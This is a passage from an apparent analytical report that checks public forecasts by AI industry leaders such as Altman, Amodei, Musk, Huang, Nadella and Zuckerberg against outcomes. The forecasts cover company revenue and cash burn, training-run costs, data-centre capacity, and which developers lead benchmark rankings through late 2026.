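| Early 2025 | OpenAI | Burn of about $7 billion | 2025 | About $8 billion | Borne out |
| Early 2025 | OpenAI | Burn of about $8 billion | 2026 | About $45 billion | Right in direction but wrong in size or date |
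| Autumn 2025 | OpenAI | Burn of $17 billion | 2026 | About $45 billion | Right in direction but wrong in size or date |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI | Burn of $25 billion | 2026 | About $45 billion | Right in direction but wrong in size or date |
| Autumn 2025 | OpenAI | Revenue of $30 billion | 2026 | About $35 billion | Borne out |
| Oct 2026 | OpenAI | Annualised revenue of at least $70 billion | End of 2026 | $50 billion in November, no growth in two months | Wrong |
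| Early 2025 | OpenAI | Burn of about $11 billion | 2028 | Latest forecast $85 billion | Not yet due |
| Early 2025 | OpenAI | Positive cash flow of about $41 billion | 2030 | – | Not yet due |
| Late 2026 | OpenAI | Revenue of about $105 billion | 2027 | – | Not yet due |
| Feb 2025 | Anthropic | Revenue of $2.2 billion (base case) | 2025 | $4.6 billion | Right in direction but wrong in size or date |
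| Feb 2025 | Anthropic | Burn of $3 billion | 2025 | About $2.8 billion on a late estimate | Borne out |
| Feb 2025 | Anthropic | Stops burning cash | 2027 | Positive operating cash flow in 2026 | Borne out |
| Summer 2025 | Anthropic | Revenue of up to $15.2 billion | 2026 | $33.2 billion in nine months | Right in direction but wrong in size or date |
| Summer 2025 | Anthropic | Burns about a third of revenue | 2026 | Positive operating cash flow | Wrong |
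| Early 2026 | Anthropic | Revenue of up to $18 billion | 2026 | $33.2 billion in nine months | Right in direction but wrong in size or date |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic | Cash flow not positive until 2028 | 2028 | Positive operating cash flow in 2026 | Wrong |
| Dec 2025 | Amodei | Anthropic's revenue likely to pass OpenAI's | Dec 2026 | $17 billion against $10 billion in the third quarter | Borne out |
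| Summer 2025 | Anthropic | Revenue of up to $70 billion | 2028 | – | Not yet due |

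## Public forecasts of training costs and computing capacity

AI leaders have made some of their boldest forecasts in interviews and public announcements, where a wrong number carries less legal risk than it would in a prospectus. They often conflate the cost of training one model, a company's annual spending on compute, and the whole industry's investment in data centres.

### How outsiders estimate each amount

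Developers seldom publish the cost of a final training run. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, looked at 62 AI systems, including 27 closed ones, whose developers do not publish the model weights. Nineteen of the closed systems had no public estimate of training compute, including all those released in 2026.

Researchers estimate undisclosed training costs by multiplying the number of chip-hours used by an hourly price. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 246 million hours on H100 chips, which comes to $490 million at a rental price of about $2 an hour. It got the same answer by a second method, which adds the cost of electricity to the value that purchased chips lose during the run. The agreement is weak confirmation, because both methods use the same number of chip-hours, which Epoch inferred from vague statements by xAI.

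Estimates of training costs can span a very wide range. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which probably trained between May and September 2024, Epoch AI used ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per GPU per hour. Multiplying the three low figures gives about $130 million, and multiplying the three high ones gives about $1.2 billion. All three are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction, and the middle of each range gives $400 million to $500 million. These estimates also exclude salaries. Epoch AI found in a study of earlier models that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs, so including them could nearly double an estimate.

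A company's yearly compute spending includes all its training runs, the experiments behind them and the cost of serving users. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives Anthropic's total for the first half of 2026. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) puts the second quarter at $5.6 billion, so the expense rose by about two-thirds from the first quarter to the second.

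Industry capital spending is what the owners of data centres pay for buildings, chips and power equipment. It is the easiest of the three to measure because the big cloud companies report it every quarter. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected that they would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). It is harder to know what the money buys. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some of it pays for leases and power contracts for future capacity. Epoch AI also estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in 2026. Some of that increase probably reflects shortages rather than more computing.

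The three amounts overlap, so adding them can count the same machines twice. If Oracle builds a data centre and rents it to OpenAI, the construction is part of Oracle's capital spending and the rent is later part of OpenAI's compute bill.

### Amodei on the cost of a training run

Amodei gave three versions of his forecast in 2024. The first was on Ezra Klein's podcast, the second appears in Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway*, and the third is in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*.

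| When he spoke | Cost at the time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | About $100 million; models in training closer to $1 billion | $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026 |
| Mid-2024 | $100 million; models in training "more like a billion" | $10 billion or $100 billion in "2025, 2026, maybe 2027" |
| November 2024 | About $1 billion, give or take a factor of three | A few billion in 2025, perhaps above $10 billion in 2026, $100 billion clusters by 2027 |

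"Ten or a hundred billion" spans a factor of ten, but even the lower figure would require the cost of a training run to grow a hundredfold in about three years. Epoch AI's director told Fortune (2024) that costs had been roughly tripling each year, which would multiply them by about 27 over the same period. Epoch expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Amodei's description of models already in training was roughly right. If GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to $500 million, his figure of "more like a billion" was about twice the actual cost, though Epoch's range does not rule it out.

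Public estimates suggest that Amodei's forecast of a few billion dollars for 2025 was much too high. Grok 4, one of the most expensive runs of that year with a public estimate, is estimated to have cost about half a billion dollars. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's data up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive known run had grown only about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that "now we're getting to" models that cost $10 billion to train. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion that year on all its training and research computing.

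Amodei's forecast for 2026 is harder to check because there are no estimates for the closed models released that year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final training runs. If final runs took the same share of its $32 billion training budget for 2026, they would cost $3.2 billion in total, spread across several models. A single $10 billion run would have taken nearly a third of the budget. That is possible but unlikely, so the forecast was probably wrong, though there is not enough public evidence to score it.

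Developers had enough machines for larger training runs but found better uses for them. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the largest data centre could do the work of more than 20 GPT-4 training runs every month. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5's final training used less compute than GPT-4.5's because OpenAI got better returns from post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions. OpenAI's spending on research computing still grew, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

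In November 2024, Amodei may have been talking about the cost of clusters rather than training runs. He started with the scale of "models" and finished with "clusters", and Data Center Dynamics took him to mean data centres throughout. A cluster costs far more than a single run because its chips stay in use for years afterwards. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build, according to Epoch's figures. If that cost is spread evenly over five years, a four-month run using the whole data centre costs less than $3 billion.

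If his forecast was about the cost of clusters, "above $10 billion" in 2026 was correct, though rather low, but his figure for 2024 was wrong because a cluster of 100,000 H100s already cost several billion dollars. No interpretation makes all his numbers right. They best match a company's yearly spending on compute, although they were too low for the biggest spender by 2026, when OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion.

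The $100 billion cluster that Amodei forecast isn't due until the end of 2027. He predicted "ambitions" to build one. That alone would have been an easy prediction, because the press had already reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a data centre of that size. But he also said he thought it would all actually happen, which is the claim to grade.

### Altman's and Musk's capacity plans

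| Announcement | Promised | Financed | Built and running by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's chip plan, February 2024 | $5–7 trillion, as reported | Nothing on this scale | No chip factories |
| Stargate, January 2025 | $500 billion over four years | Over $400 billion of planned projects by September 2025, largely through partners | At most about $205 billion of capacity, including the first Texas site |
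| OpenAI's commitments, November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion over eight years | OpenAI pays as it goes, with $50 billion due in 2026 | 5–6 gigawatts expected by the end of the year |
| Musk's target, July 2025 | 50 million H100-equivalents in five years | No separate budget published | About 0.3 million at one site; a second heading for 1.4 million |

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that Altman was trying to raise as much as $5 trillion to $7 trillion for chip factories and the power to run AI. The plan was never a public forecast, and Altman later denied having said he was raising $7 trillion, so the figure cannot be scored for accuracy. OpenAI went on to design a chip with Broadcom, an established manufacturer, an approach that does not require OpenAI to build its own factories.

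Altman himself announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, with Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank, and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle. The partners said they intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres for OpenAI and would "begin deploying" $100 billion immediately. That September OpenAI said the project was ahead of schedule, so the plan counts as a forecast as well as a target. The accuracy of the $100 billion pledge can't be scored, because the partners gave no completion date and builders were already working on the first site, in Abilene, Texas.

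Musk, who owned a competitor and was suing OpenAI, replied the next day that they did not have the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. He may have been right about the cash in hand, but a company that builds data centers can borrow against a customer's commitment to pay for their use. Oracle agreed in 2025 to supply OpenAI with about $300 billion of computing over five years and took on debt to build the capacity.

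In March 2026 Altman said OpenAI was training a new model at Abilene, according to *GPT 6*, a page that collects his statements. Stargate's total spending has not been published, but OpenAI's capacity gives a rough upper limit. OpenAI had about 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, and Epoch AI cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 by the end of 2026. At $38 billion a gigawatt, the growth from 2024 to the end of 2026 would cost $167 billion to $205 billion.

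That sum includes data centres that Microsoft and others built outside the venture, so Stargate has produced at most about 40% of the promised investment with almost half of the four years gone. OpenAI also described the plan as 10 gigawatts, and Stargate is about halfway to that target if the outside data centres are counted. The partners could still meet the January 2029 deadline.

OpenAI kept signing infrastructure deals. Altman put their total at about $1.4 trillion over eight years in November 2025, and Kahn put it at more than $1 trillion the next month. Some of these deals were not firm commitments. Nvidia's promised investment of up to $100 billion, for instance, depended on OpenAI installing each new gigawatt of capacity.

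In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. This is less than half the earlier total, but it also covers fewer years. The average falls from $175 billion a year to about $120 billion, and because OpenAI expected its spending to keep growing, much of the earlier total may have been planned for after 2030. Planned spending has probably grown again since, given how much OpenAI raised its forecasts of cash burn later in 2026. OpenAI also expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, which would roughly double its capacity in a year.

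One of Altman's short-term forecasts came true. In July 2025 he said OpenAI would bring well over a million GPUs online by the end of the year, and by then its capacity was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. Newer chips count for more than one H100 each, so the number of physical chips was lower, but probably still above a million. This was easier to forecast than the market because OpenAI's suppliers had already scheduled the deliveries.

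Musk wrote in July 2025 that xAI's goal was to have the equivalent of 50 million H100s online within five years. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically do, so each new generation of chips makes the target easier to reach. clawdbytes (2026), summarising an Epoch analysis, gives about 300,000 H100-equivalents for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, a planned 1.4 million for Colossus 2, and a world total of about 20 million. If both sites reach those figures by the end of 2026, xAI's capacity will have to multiply by about 2.5 each year to meet the goal by July 2030.

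The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown at that rate since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so meeting the target would let Musk's company keep pace with the industry but not take the lead. Epoch AI thinks the company was probably fifth among the leading developers at the end of 2025, and the company has since agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Musk called his figure a goal, so it is a forecast only in a loose sense.

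### Anthropic's caution and its cost

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why, if he expected AI as capable as a "country of geniuses" within a few years, he was not buying every chip he could get. Amodei replied that Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year, a rate that would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build, so he had to order computing capacity before he knew whether that growth would continue. He said that if he bought $1 trillion a year of computing and revenue was $800 billion, the company could not avoid bankruptcy, and the same would happen if the growth came a year late.

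The argument is sound, and it explains how someone can sincerely predict enormous demand and still decline to risk the company on that prediction. Patel objected that a competitor might take the risk, but Amodei thought the competitor might go bankrupt first.

In 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about eightfold by the end of October, slightly faster than the tenfold yearly pace that Amodei had considered too risky to plan for. Because of that caution, the company had to rent computing capacity on costly short-term deals. By the time it filed to go public in October, it had signed seven contracts worth a total of $630 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a somewhat lower total. Tully reports that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of the $630 billion, so it now carries much the same risk that Amodei described in February.

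### DeepSeek and the prediction that AI would need less money

DeepSeek released its R1 model the day before Altman announced Stargate. In its technical paper on V3, the model R1 was built on, DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, as investors worried that frontier AI might need far fewer chips. Trump, who had presented Stargate six days earlier, said companies might now be able to spend less and get the same result. In March Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said he saw the beginning of a bubble in data centres. He thought American companies were investing ahead of demand and that sums such as $500 billion were not entirely necessary.

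DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covered chip time for one run and, as the company stated in its paper, excluded earlier research and experiments. The fair comparison is with other final runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month after R1, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, according to a company statement reproduced by Willison (2025). DeepSeek's run was perhaps five or ten times cheaper. That is a real saving, but far smaller than the gap between $5.6 million and the billions in American research budgets.

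Nadella answered the panic with an idea from nineteenth-century economics. William Stanley Jevons had observed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. If the price of computing halves and people use three times as much, total spending rises by half. Nadella predicted that use of AI would "skyrocket" in this way. In an essay the same month, Amodei made a different argument, that developers would put any savings into training better models because a more intelligent model is worth so much. Both men ran companies that would suffer if investors lost faith in big budgets.

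Capital spending rose. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and their plans for 2026, as reported by Fortune that October, total as much as $740 billion. Even if the companies had settled their 2025 budgets before R1 became known, they went on to exceed them. Two weeks after R1's release, Alphabet said it would spend about $75 billion in 2025. It spent about $91 billion and plans to spend up to $205 billion in 2026.

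Demand has also grown faster than supply, which counts against Tsai. In mid-2026 Epoch AI published a rough estimate that the world's capacity to produce AI text was growing three to four times a year while demand grew about ten times. Axios reported a shortage of computing despite record budgets. Tsai was wrong that customers would not need the capacity, but he may yet be right about a bubble, since investors can overpay for something useful.

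The prediction that spending would rise was correct, but it is less clear that efficiency caused the increase. Models became much better at programming and other long tasks over the same two years, and customers might have paid for that even at the old prices. R1 itself was a new kind of model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, which uses more computing for each question. Nobody has separated the effect of cheaper computing from that of better models.

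### Huang's industry forecasts

Huang's first forecast was too low, even though he sells the chips and has a reason to predict high spending. In February 2024, an interviewer asked him about the trillions of dollars Altman was reportedly seeking, and he said faster chips would limit the cost. He said the world had about $1 trillion worth of data centres and would have $2 trillion worth in four or five years. The four companies above will have spent about $1.15 trillion in 2025 and 2026 alone. Not all of that is for data centres, but with other companies' spending included, the industry clearly added the extra $1 trillion sooner than Huang predicted.

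In March 2025, two months after the DeepSeek panic, he raised his forecast to $1 trillion of data-centre spending a year by 2028. Epoch AI now estimates that the industry's capital spending on AI is nearly that high, two years ahead of his date. In August 2025 he spoke of $3 trillion to $4 trillion of AI infrastructure by the end of the decade. If he meant a cumulative total, the industry should reach it well before 2030, because five companies had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by October 2026, according to Bloomberg. If he meant a yearly rate, spending still has to triple or quadruple.

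Amodei's forecast in the February 2026 interview was higher still. He estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts that year and would roughly triple the amount annually, reaching about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. The computing power of chips sold has grown by 2.5 times a year, and electrical power should grow more slowly than that, because each generation of chips does more work per watt. Even if electrical power grew by 2.5 times a year from the middle of his range, it would reach only about 195 gigawatts in 2029, so growth would have to speed up for his forecast to be right.

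Expanding computing capacity also requires funding. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Beyond that point they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to build faster than their businesses grow, so any forecast of capacity in 2028 depends partly on assumptions about what lenders will do.

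| Date | Speaker | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | Altman (reported) | $5–7 trillion for chips and power | None | He disowned the figure | Cannot be scored |
| Feb 2024 | Huang | World's data centres grow from $1 trillion to $2 trillion | 2028–29 | Passed by 2026 | Right in direction but wrong in size or date |
| Mid-2024 | Amodei | Models in training cost about $1 billion | None | GPT-4.5 cost about $0.4–0.5 billion | Right in direction but wrong in size or date |
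| Mid-2024 | Amodei | Runs reach $10 billion or $100 billion | 2027 | – | Not yet due |
| Nov 2024 | Amodei | Runs reach a few billion dollars | 2025 | Grok 4 cost about $0.5 billion | Right in direction but wrong in size or date |
| Nov 2024 | Amodei | Runs pass $10 billion | 2026 | No public estimates; probably missed | Cannot be scored |
| Nov 2024 | Amodei | $100 billion clusters | 2027 | – | Not yet due |
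| Jan 2025 | Altman and partners | Stargate begins deploying $100 billion immediately | None | No finishing date given | Cannot be scored |
| Jan 2025 | Altman and partners | Stargate invests $500 billion | Jan 2029 | At most about $205 billion | Not yet due |
| Jan 2025 | Musk | Stargate's backers lack the money | None | Funds held at the time not public | Cannot be scored |
| Jan 2025 | Nadella | Use of AI soars as it gets cheaper | None | Demand outran supply | Borne out |
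| Jan 2025 | Amodei | Developers spend more as training gets more efficient | None | Compute spending rose steeply | Borne out |
| Mar 2025 | Tsai | US companies are building more than customers need | None | Shortage of computing in 2026 | Wrong |
| Mar 2025 | Huang | $1 trillion a year of data-centre spending | 2028 | Nearly $1 trillion in 2026 | Borne out |
| July 2025 | Altman | OpenAI has well over a million GPUs online | Dec 2025 | Equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s | Borne out |
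| July 2025 | Musk | xAI has 50 million H100-equivalents | July 2030 | Under 2 million | Not yet due |
| Aug 2025 | Huang | $3–4 trillion of AI infrastructure | 2030 | – | Not yet due |
| Nov 2025 | Altman | OpenAI spends about $1.4 trillion | 2033 | Plan of $600 billion by 2030 | Not yet due |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI | At least 10 gigawatts of capacity | 2027 | 5–6 gigawatts expected at end of 2026 | Not yet due |
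| Feb 2026 | Amodei | Industry builds about 300 gigawatts in a year | 2029 | – | Not yet due |

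## Claims about who could still compete

Investors are more willing to pay for data centres if they expect the company using them to stay ahead of its competitors. In early 2023, Anthropic told investors in a pitch deck that they could expect this. TechCrunch obtained the deck and published parts of it that April.

### Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck

Anthropic planned a "frontier model", provisionally named Claude-Next, that would be ten times more capable than the strongest AI at the time. The company expected to spend $1 billion on the model over 18 months and wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. It estimated that training would take around 10²⁵ operations on clusters with "tens of thousands of GPUs". Anthropic told investors that models like this could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies that trained the best ones in 2025 and 2026 would be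 "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the month before TechCrunch's report, took about twice 10²⁵ operations, though TechCrunch described 10²⁵ as several orders of magnitude more than the biggest existing models had used. The run would also have taken only a small part of the budget. Nvidia's A100, the usual data-centre chip at the time, could do 312 trillion operations a second, and developers typically achieved about 40% of that. At that rate the run would need 22 million chip-hours, or about three months on 10,000 chips. At $2 an hour it would cost roughly $45 million, less than a twentieth of the $1 billion. The rest would presumably have gone on experiments, staff and other models.

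Developers soon used more compute than the deck had planned for. Applying the same arithmetic to Epoch's estimate of 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4, released in mid-2025, gives about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, 35 times the deck's figure. Anthropic also raised more than it had asked for. Kahn reported that Amazon alone has committed $8 billion, and Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was nearly twice the amount it had sought to raise for two years. This report does not grade Anthropic's budget and fundraising target, because they were plans, or the "could begin to automate" claim, because it is too weak to score.

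The claim about catching up is a forecast, and it matters to the race argument because, if it is true, a company that falls behind in 2026 has lost the race for good. Anthropic also had an obvious reason to make it, since investors commit money sooner when they think an opportunity is about to end.

By "anyone", Anthropic may have meant only newcomers, in which case it could have believed the claim while planning merely to keep pace with OpenAI. Or it may have meant that whoever had the best model would leave even the other leaders behind. Investors might well have understood it in this stronger sense, but the narrower reading is graded here because it better fits the deck's use of the plural "companies".

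Here, a developer outside the leading group catches up if it takes or ties for first place on a broad, independently run test. "Subsequent cycles" are the generations of models after those of 2025 and 2026, so it is too early to judge the forecast, though there is already some evidence about whether leads last.

### Who was ahead in late 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of knowledge, coding, science and office work into an Intelligence Index. On the website Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and choose the one they prefer. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology.

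| Date in 2026 | Ranking | First place | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Intelligence Index, old version | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 48 |
| 30 September | Intelligence Index, old version | Gemini 4 Argon draws level at 53 | GPT-6.1 Sol, 52 |
| 27 October | Intelligence Index, new version | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | GPT-6 Astra, 57; Gemini 4 Argon, 50 |
| 28 October | Intelligence Index, new version | Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |
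| 18 November | Intelligence Index, new version | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra, about 62; Gemini 4 Neon, 61 |
| 16–22 November | Arena | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 | Meta's Muse Wonder fourth, 1511; Claude Fable 5.2 seventh, 1503 |
| 26 November | GDPx | GPT-6.2 Astra | – |

Claude is Anthropic's family of models, GPT is OpenAI's and Gemini is Google's. First place on the index passed from Anthropic to Google and back in about three weeks. Google took first place one day after Artificial Analysis launched the new version of the index, according to the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and only selected users could try the model then.

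Small leads on the index depend heavily on which tests go into it. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra had the same score at the end of September, but four weeks later they were seven points apart because Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests. No model led all nine new tests. Anthropic's models led four, OpenAI's led two, and Google's, Meta's and Moonshot AI's led one each.

The Arena results look quite different. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of the votes, listed only Google, Meta and Anthropic models in the top eight places in mid-November, with none from OpenAI. A week later 凤凰网 listed Claude Fable 5.2, the index leader, in seventh place. Arena uses the Elo system from chess, in which a model rated *d* points higher should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of its contests. Gemini 4 Carbon's 24-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 therefore means that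 voters would prefer its answer about 53% of the time, a difference most users would hardly notice.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though it judged the model bad at software engineering. So in the second half of November, three broad rankings each put a different company first.

Public rankings can understate a company's lead when its strongest models are not widely available. When Claude Opus 4.8 took first place in mid-2026, Anthropic already had a stronger class of model that it had not yet released widely, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*. Opus 4.8 held first place for about a week before Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overtook it.

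### Newcomers and recovering giants

Google regained the lead after falling behind. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) notes that Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a new large closed model. On the old index, its previous large closed model scored 30 and its best small model 41, while the leaders scored 53. Argon closed the gap, and Carbon took first place four weeks later. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported that by 18 November Google had released four models in seven weeks.

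But Google designs its own chips, owns its data centres and had trained one of the best models of 2025. Its recovery is strong evidence that a rich company can make up lost ground in months, but almost no evidence that a newcomer could. The same goes for Meta, which had fallen well behind in 2025 but was five points behind the leader on the index in September 2026 and third on Arena in mid-November. Meta has not taken first place on any of these rankings, so by the definition above it has come close but not caught up.

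One newcomer, xAI, did catch up. Musk started it in March 2023, a month before the deck leaked, and in July 2025 Artificial Analysis ranked its Grok 4 first, ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google. Catching up took 28 months and an enormous amount of money. It is also consistent with the deck, in which Anthropic implied that newcomers could still catch up until 2025 or 2026.

xAI had one of the best models of 2025 in Grok 4 but fell behind within 16 months, which counts against the deck. By late October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the index. The next model scored 50, so xAI's best was at least eight points behind the leader. xAI's newer Grok 4.7 did beat Gemini 4 Carbon on one test of office work.

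No company founded since xAI has led a broad ranking. Moonshot AI, also founded in 2023, came closest in October with a model 12 points behind the leader. Mira Murati left OpenAI and founded Thinking Machines, whose small open model Inkling 2 Mini scored 20, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). That is far below the leader's 65, but a small model is a poor guide to what the company could do with a large one.

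There is also some evidence of a lasting lead for Anthropic, which held or shared first place on the index in June, in September, on 27 October and in mid-November 2026. It would not be expected to do so that often if chance alone determined which of three companies came first, although critics of the deck can point to the narrow margins and the other two rankings.

So far, Anthropic looks roughly right that outsiders would struggle, but wrong if it meant that one company would pull away from the rest. The prediction about outsiders may not hold in 2027, when a modest improvement by Meta would be enough to refute it.

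### Altman on three engineers and $10 million

When Altman visited India in June 2023, the investor Rajan Anandan, who had formerly run Google's business there, asked him how an Indian start-up might build a foundation model, a large general-purpose model like those OpenAI trains. Zee News quotes Altman as replying that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models". He added that people should try anyway, and that he believed both things.

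Many reports left out the terms of the question. According to Analytics Drift, Anandan had asked about a team of three very clever engineers with $10 million, specifically not $100 million. Headlines presented Altman's answer about this tiny team as a judgment on India.

DeepSeek's success seemed to prove Altman wrong in January 2025. On a second visit to India that February, he said people had taken his remark out of context. According to Storyboard18, he said he had made it at "a very specific time" in the history of scaling. He still thought it expensive to stay at the frontier of pre-trained models, but he now considered low-cost models feasible.

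The explanation is fair about the context but shifts the subject a little. His 2023 answer was about competing with OpenAI's best models, not about building a cheap model that does something useful. That forecast was correct, and he did not need to retreat from it. No team with $10 million in total has built a model that competes with OpenAI's leading ones. DeepSeek's $5.6 million was only part of its budget, and the company had far more than three engineers.

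It was also an easy forecast because the sum was so small. A start-up with 20 or 50 times as much money would have been a better test. Mistral, which raised €105 million that same month, is still in business but has not caught up with the leaders.

Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that relatively few companies would be able to build the most advanced models, because of the resources required. That was correct. In January 2025, days after the DeepSeek panic, he wrote that OpenAI would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years". GPT-4 had gone about a year without a clear equal. By the end of 2026 OpenAI was second on the Intelligence Index and had no consistent lead, so if anything he was too optimistic.

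Leaders tended to say the race was over if their company was ahead and still open if it was behind. OpenAI was well ahead in 2023 when Altman called competition hopeless. Amazon was behind, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told The Information that the industry was "like three steps into this marathon". Jassy was right that little had been settled, because the best-ranked developer and the one with the highest revenue have both changed since then.

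### Zuckerberg's and Musk's promises to lead

In July 2024 Zuckerberg published a letter on open models along with the largest version of Llama 3. He wrote that Meta expected future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry, starting the following year. This expectation had some basis, since Fortune (2024) judged that Llama had mostly caught up with closed competitors after being a generation behind a year earlier.

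The forecast was wrong. Llama 4 came out in April 2025 to a poor reception, and Meta postponed the largest version. No Llama model took first place on a broad ranking in 2025 or 2026, and Meta's leading models are now called Muse. Zuckerberg seems to have assumed that because Llama was gaining on its competitors, it would go on to pass them. A company that is behind can learn from what the leaders have shown to work, but it loses that advantage once it catches up.

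Zuckerberg also predicted that AI would develop as operating systems had, with open models playing the part of Linux, the free system that displaced closed versions of Unix. This has not happened. When Meta returned to open releases in August 2026, Fortune (2026) described an American market increasingly dominated by closed developers. On the October index, the best model with downloadable weights scored 32, against 58 for the leader. Moonshot had a higher-ranked model that it had not yet released for download. The forecast cannot be scored, because Zuckerberg gave no date and Linux took many years to displace Unix.

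The gap between closed models and open ones, including Moonshot's, was three points on the old index and 12 on the new one. It widened because the tests changed, not because open models got worse. The new index relies more on questions that developers cannot see beforehand, which suggests that the older tests made open models look better than they were. Sernau's 2023 memo at Google relied on comparisons that favored open models in the same way.

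In July 2024, as xAI began training on 100,000 H100s in Memphis, Musk wrote that this would help it to have the world's most powerful AI "by every metric by December this year". Grok 3 arrived two months late, in February 2025. It immediately ranked first on Arena but did not lead on every test. Musk had claimed too much, but he was right that xAI was about to reach the frontier, which many people doubted at the time.

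His next forecast was much less accurate. In August 2025 he wrote that xAI would soon be far beyond every company except Google, and would then pass Google by a wide margin. "Soon" is vague, but 15 months later xAI was behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and was renting much of its computing power to Anthropic. He made the forecast only a month after Grok 4 took first place, when it was hard for xAI to judge how long it would stay there.

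### Interchangeable models and unequal revenue

Nadella said in the winter of 2024–25 that models were becoming commoditised, meaning customers would treat them as interchangeable. In February 2025 he added that there might be a few closed models but that an open alternative would stop any of them taking the whole market. Microsoft sells cloud services and office software that can run on anyone's models, so it would benefit if models were cheap and similar.

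Customers do switch between AI companies' models, and some use several at once. Kahn reported that Microsoft moved some Excel and PowerPoint features from OpenAI's models to Claude because Claude handled them better. The design company Figma used Claude for one product and kept OpenAI's and Google's models for others. Microsoft's GitHub now sells a coding tool that divides work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The tool scores within two points of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding index at half the cost.

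If models were interchangeable, however, customers would buy the cheapest. Among the ten best models on the October index, the most expensive cost more than 13 times as much per average task as the cheapest. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored within four points of Claude Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost. In November the leading model cost $26.54 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, while Gemini 4 Neon scored four points lower and cost $6.44. Anthropic's models were expensive, yet the company was growing faster than OpenAI. Kahn found that most businesses would pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy on important work.

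Nadella was right that customers would find it easy to switch developers, but he overestimated how alike the models would become. His claim about open models cannot be scored. No company has taken the whole market, but closed competitors alone might have prevented that.

The companies rank differently by revenue. OpenAI had 74% of its combined revenue with Anthropic in 2025, but only 37% in the third quarter of 2026. By mid-2025, Anthropic already had more revenue than OpenAI from customers who build the companies' models into their own software ($3.1 billion against $2.9 billion). A survey by Menlo Ventures found that Anthropic had about a third of the business market in 2025, OpenAI 25% and Google about 20%. OpenAI disputed those figures, and Menlo had an interest in the result as an investor in Anthropic.

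Google and Meta do not publish separate revenue figures for their models, so nobody can calculate revenue shares for the whole industry. This gap matters most for Google, which can add a model to its search engine and office software without charging separately for it. Google rose from third to first on the index in a single day in October, and no public revenue figure could have shown the change.

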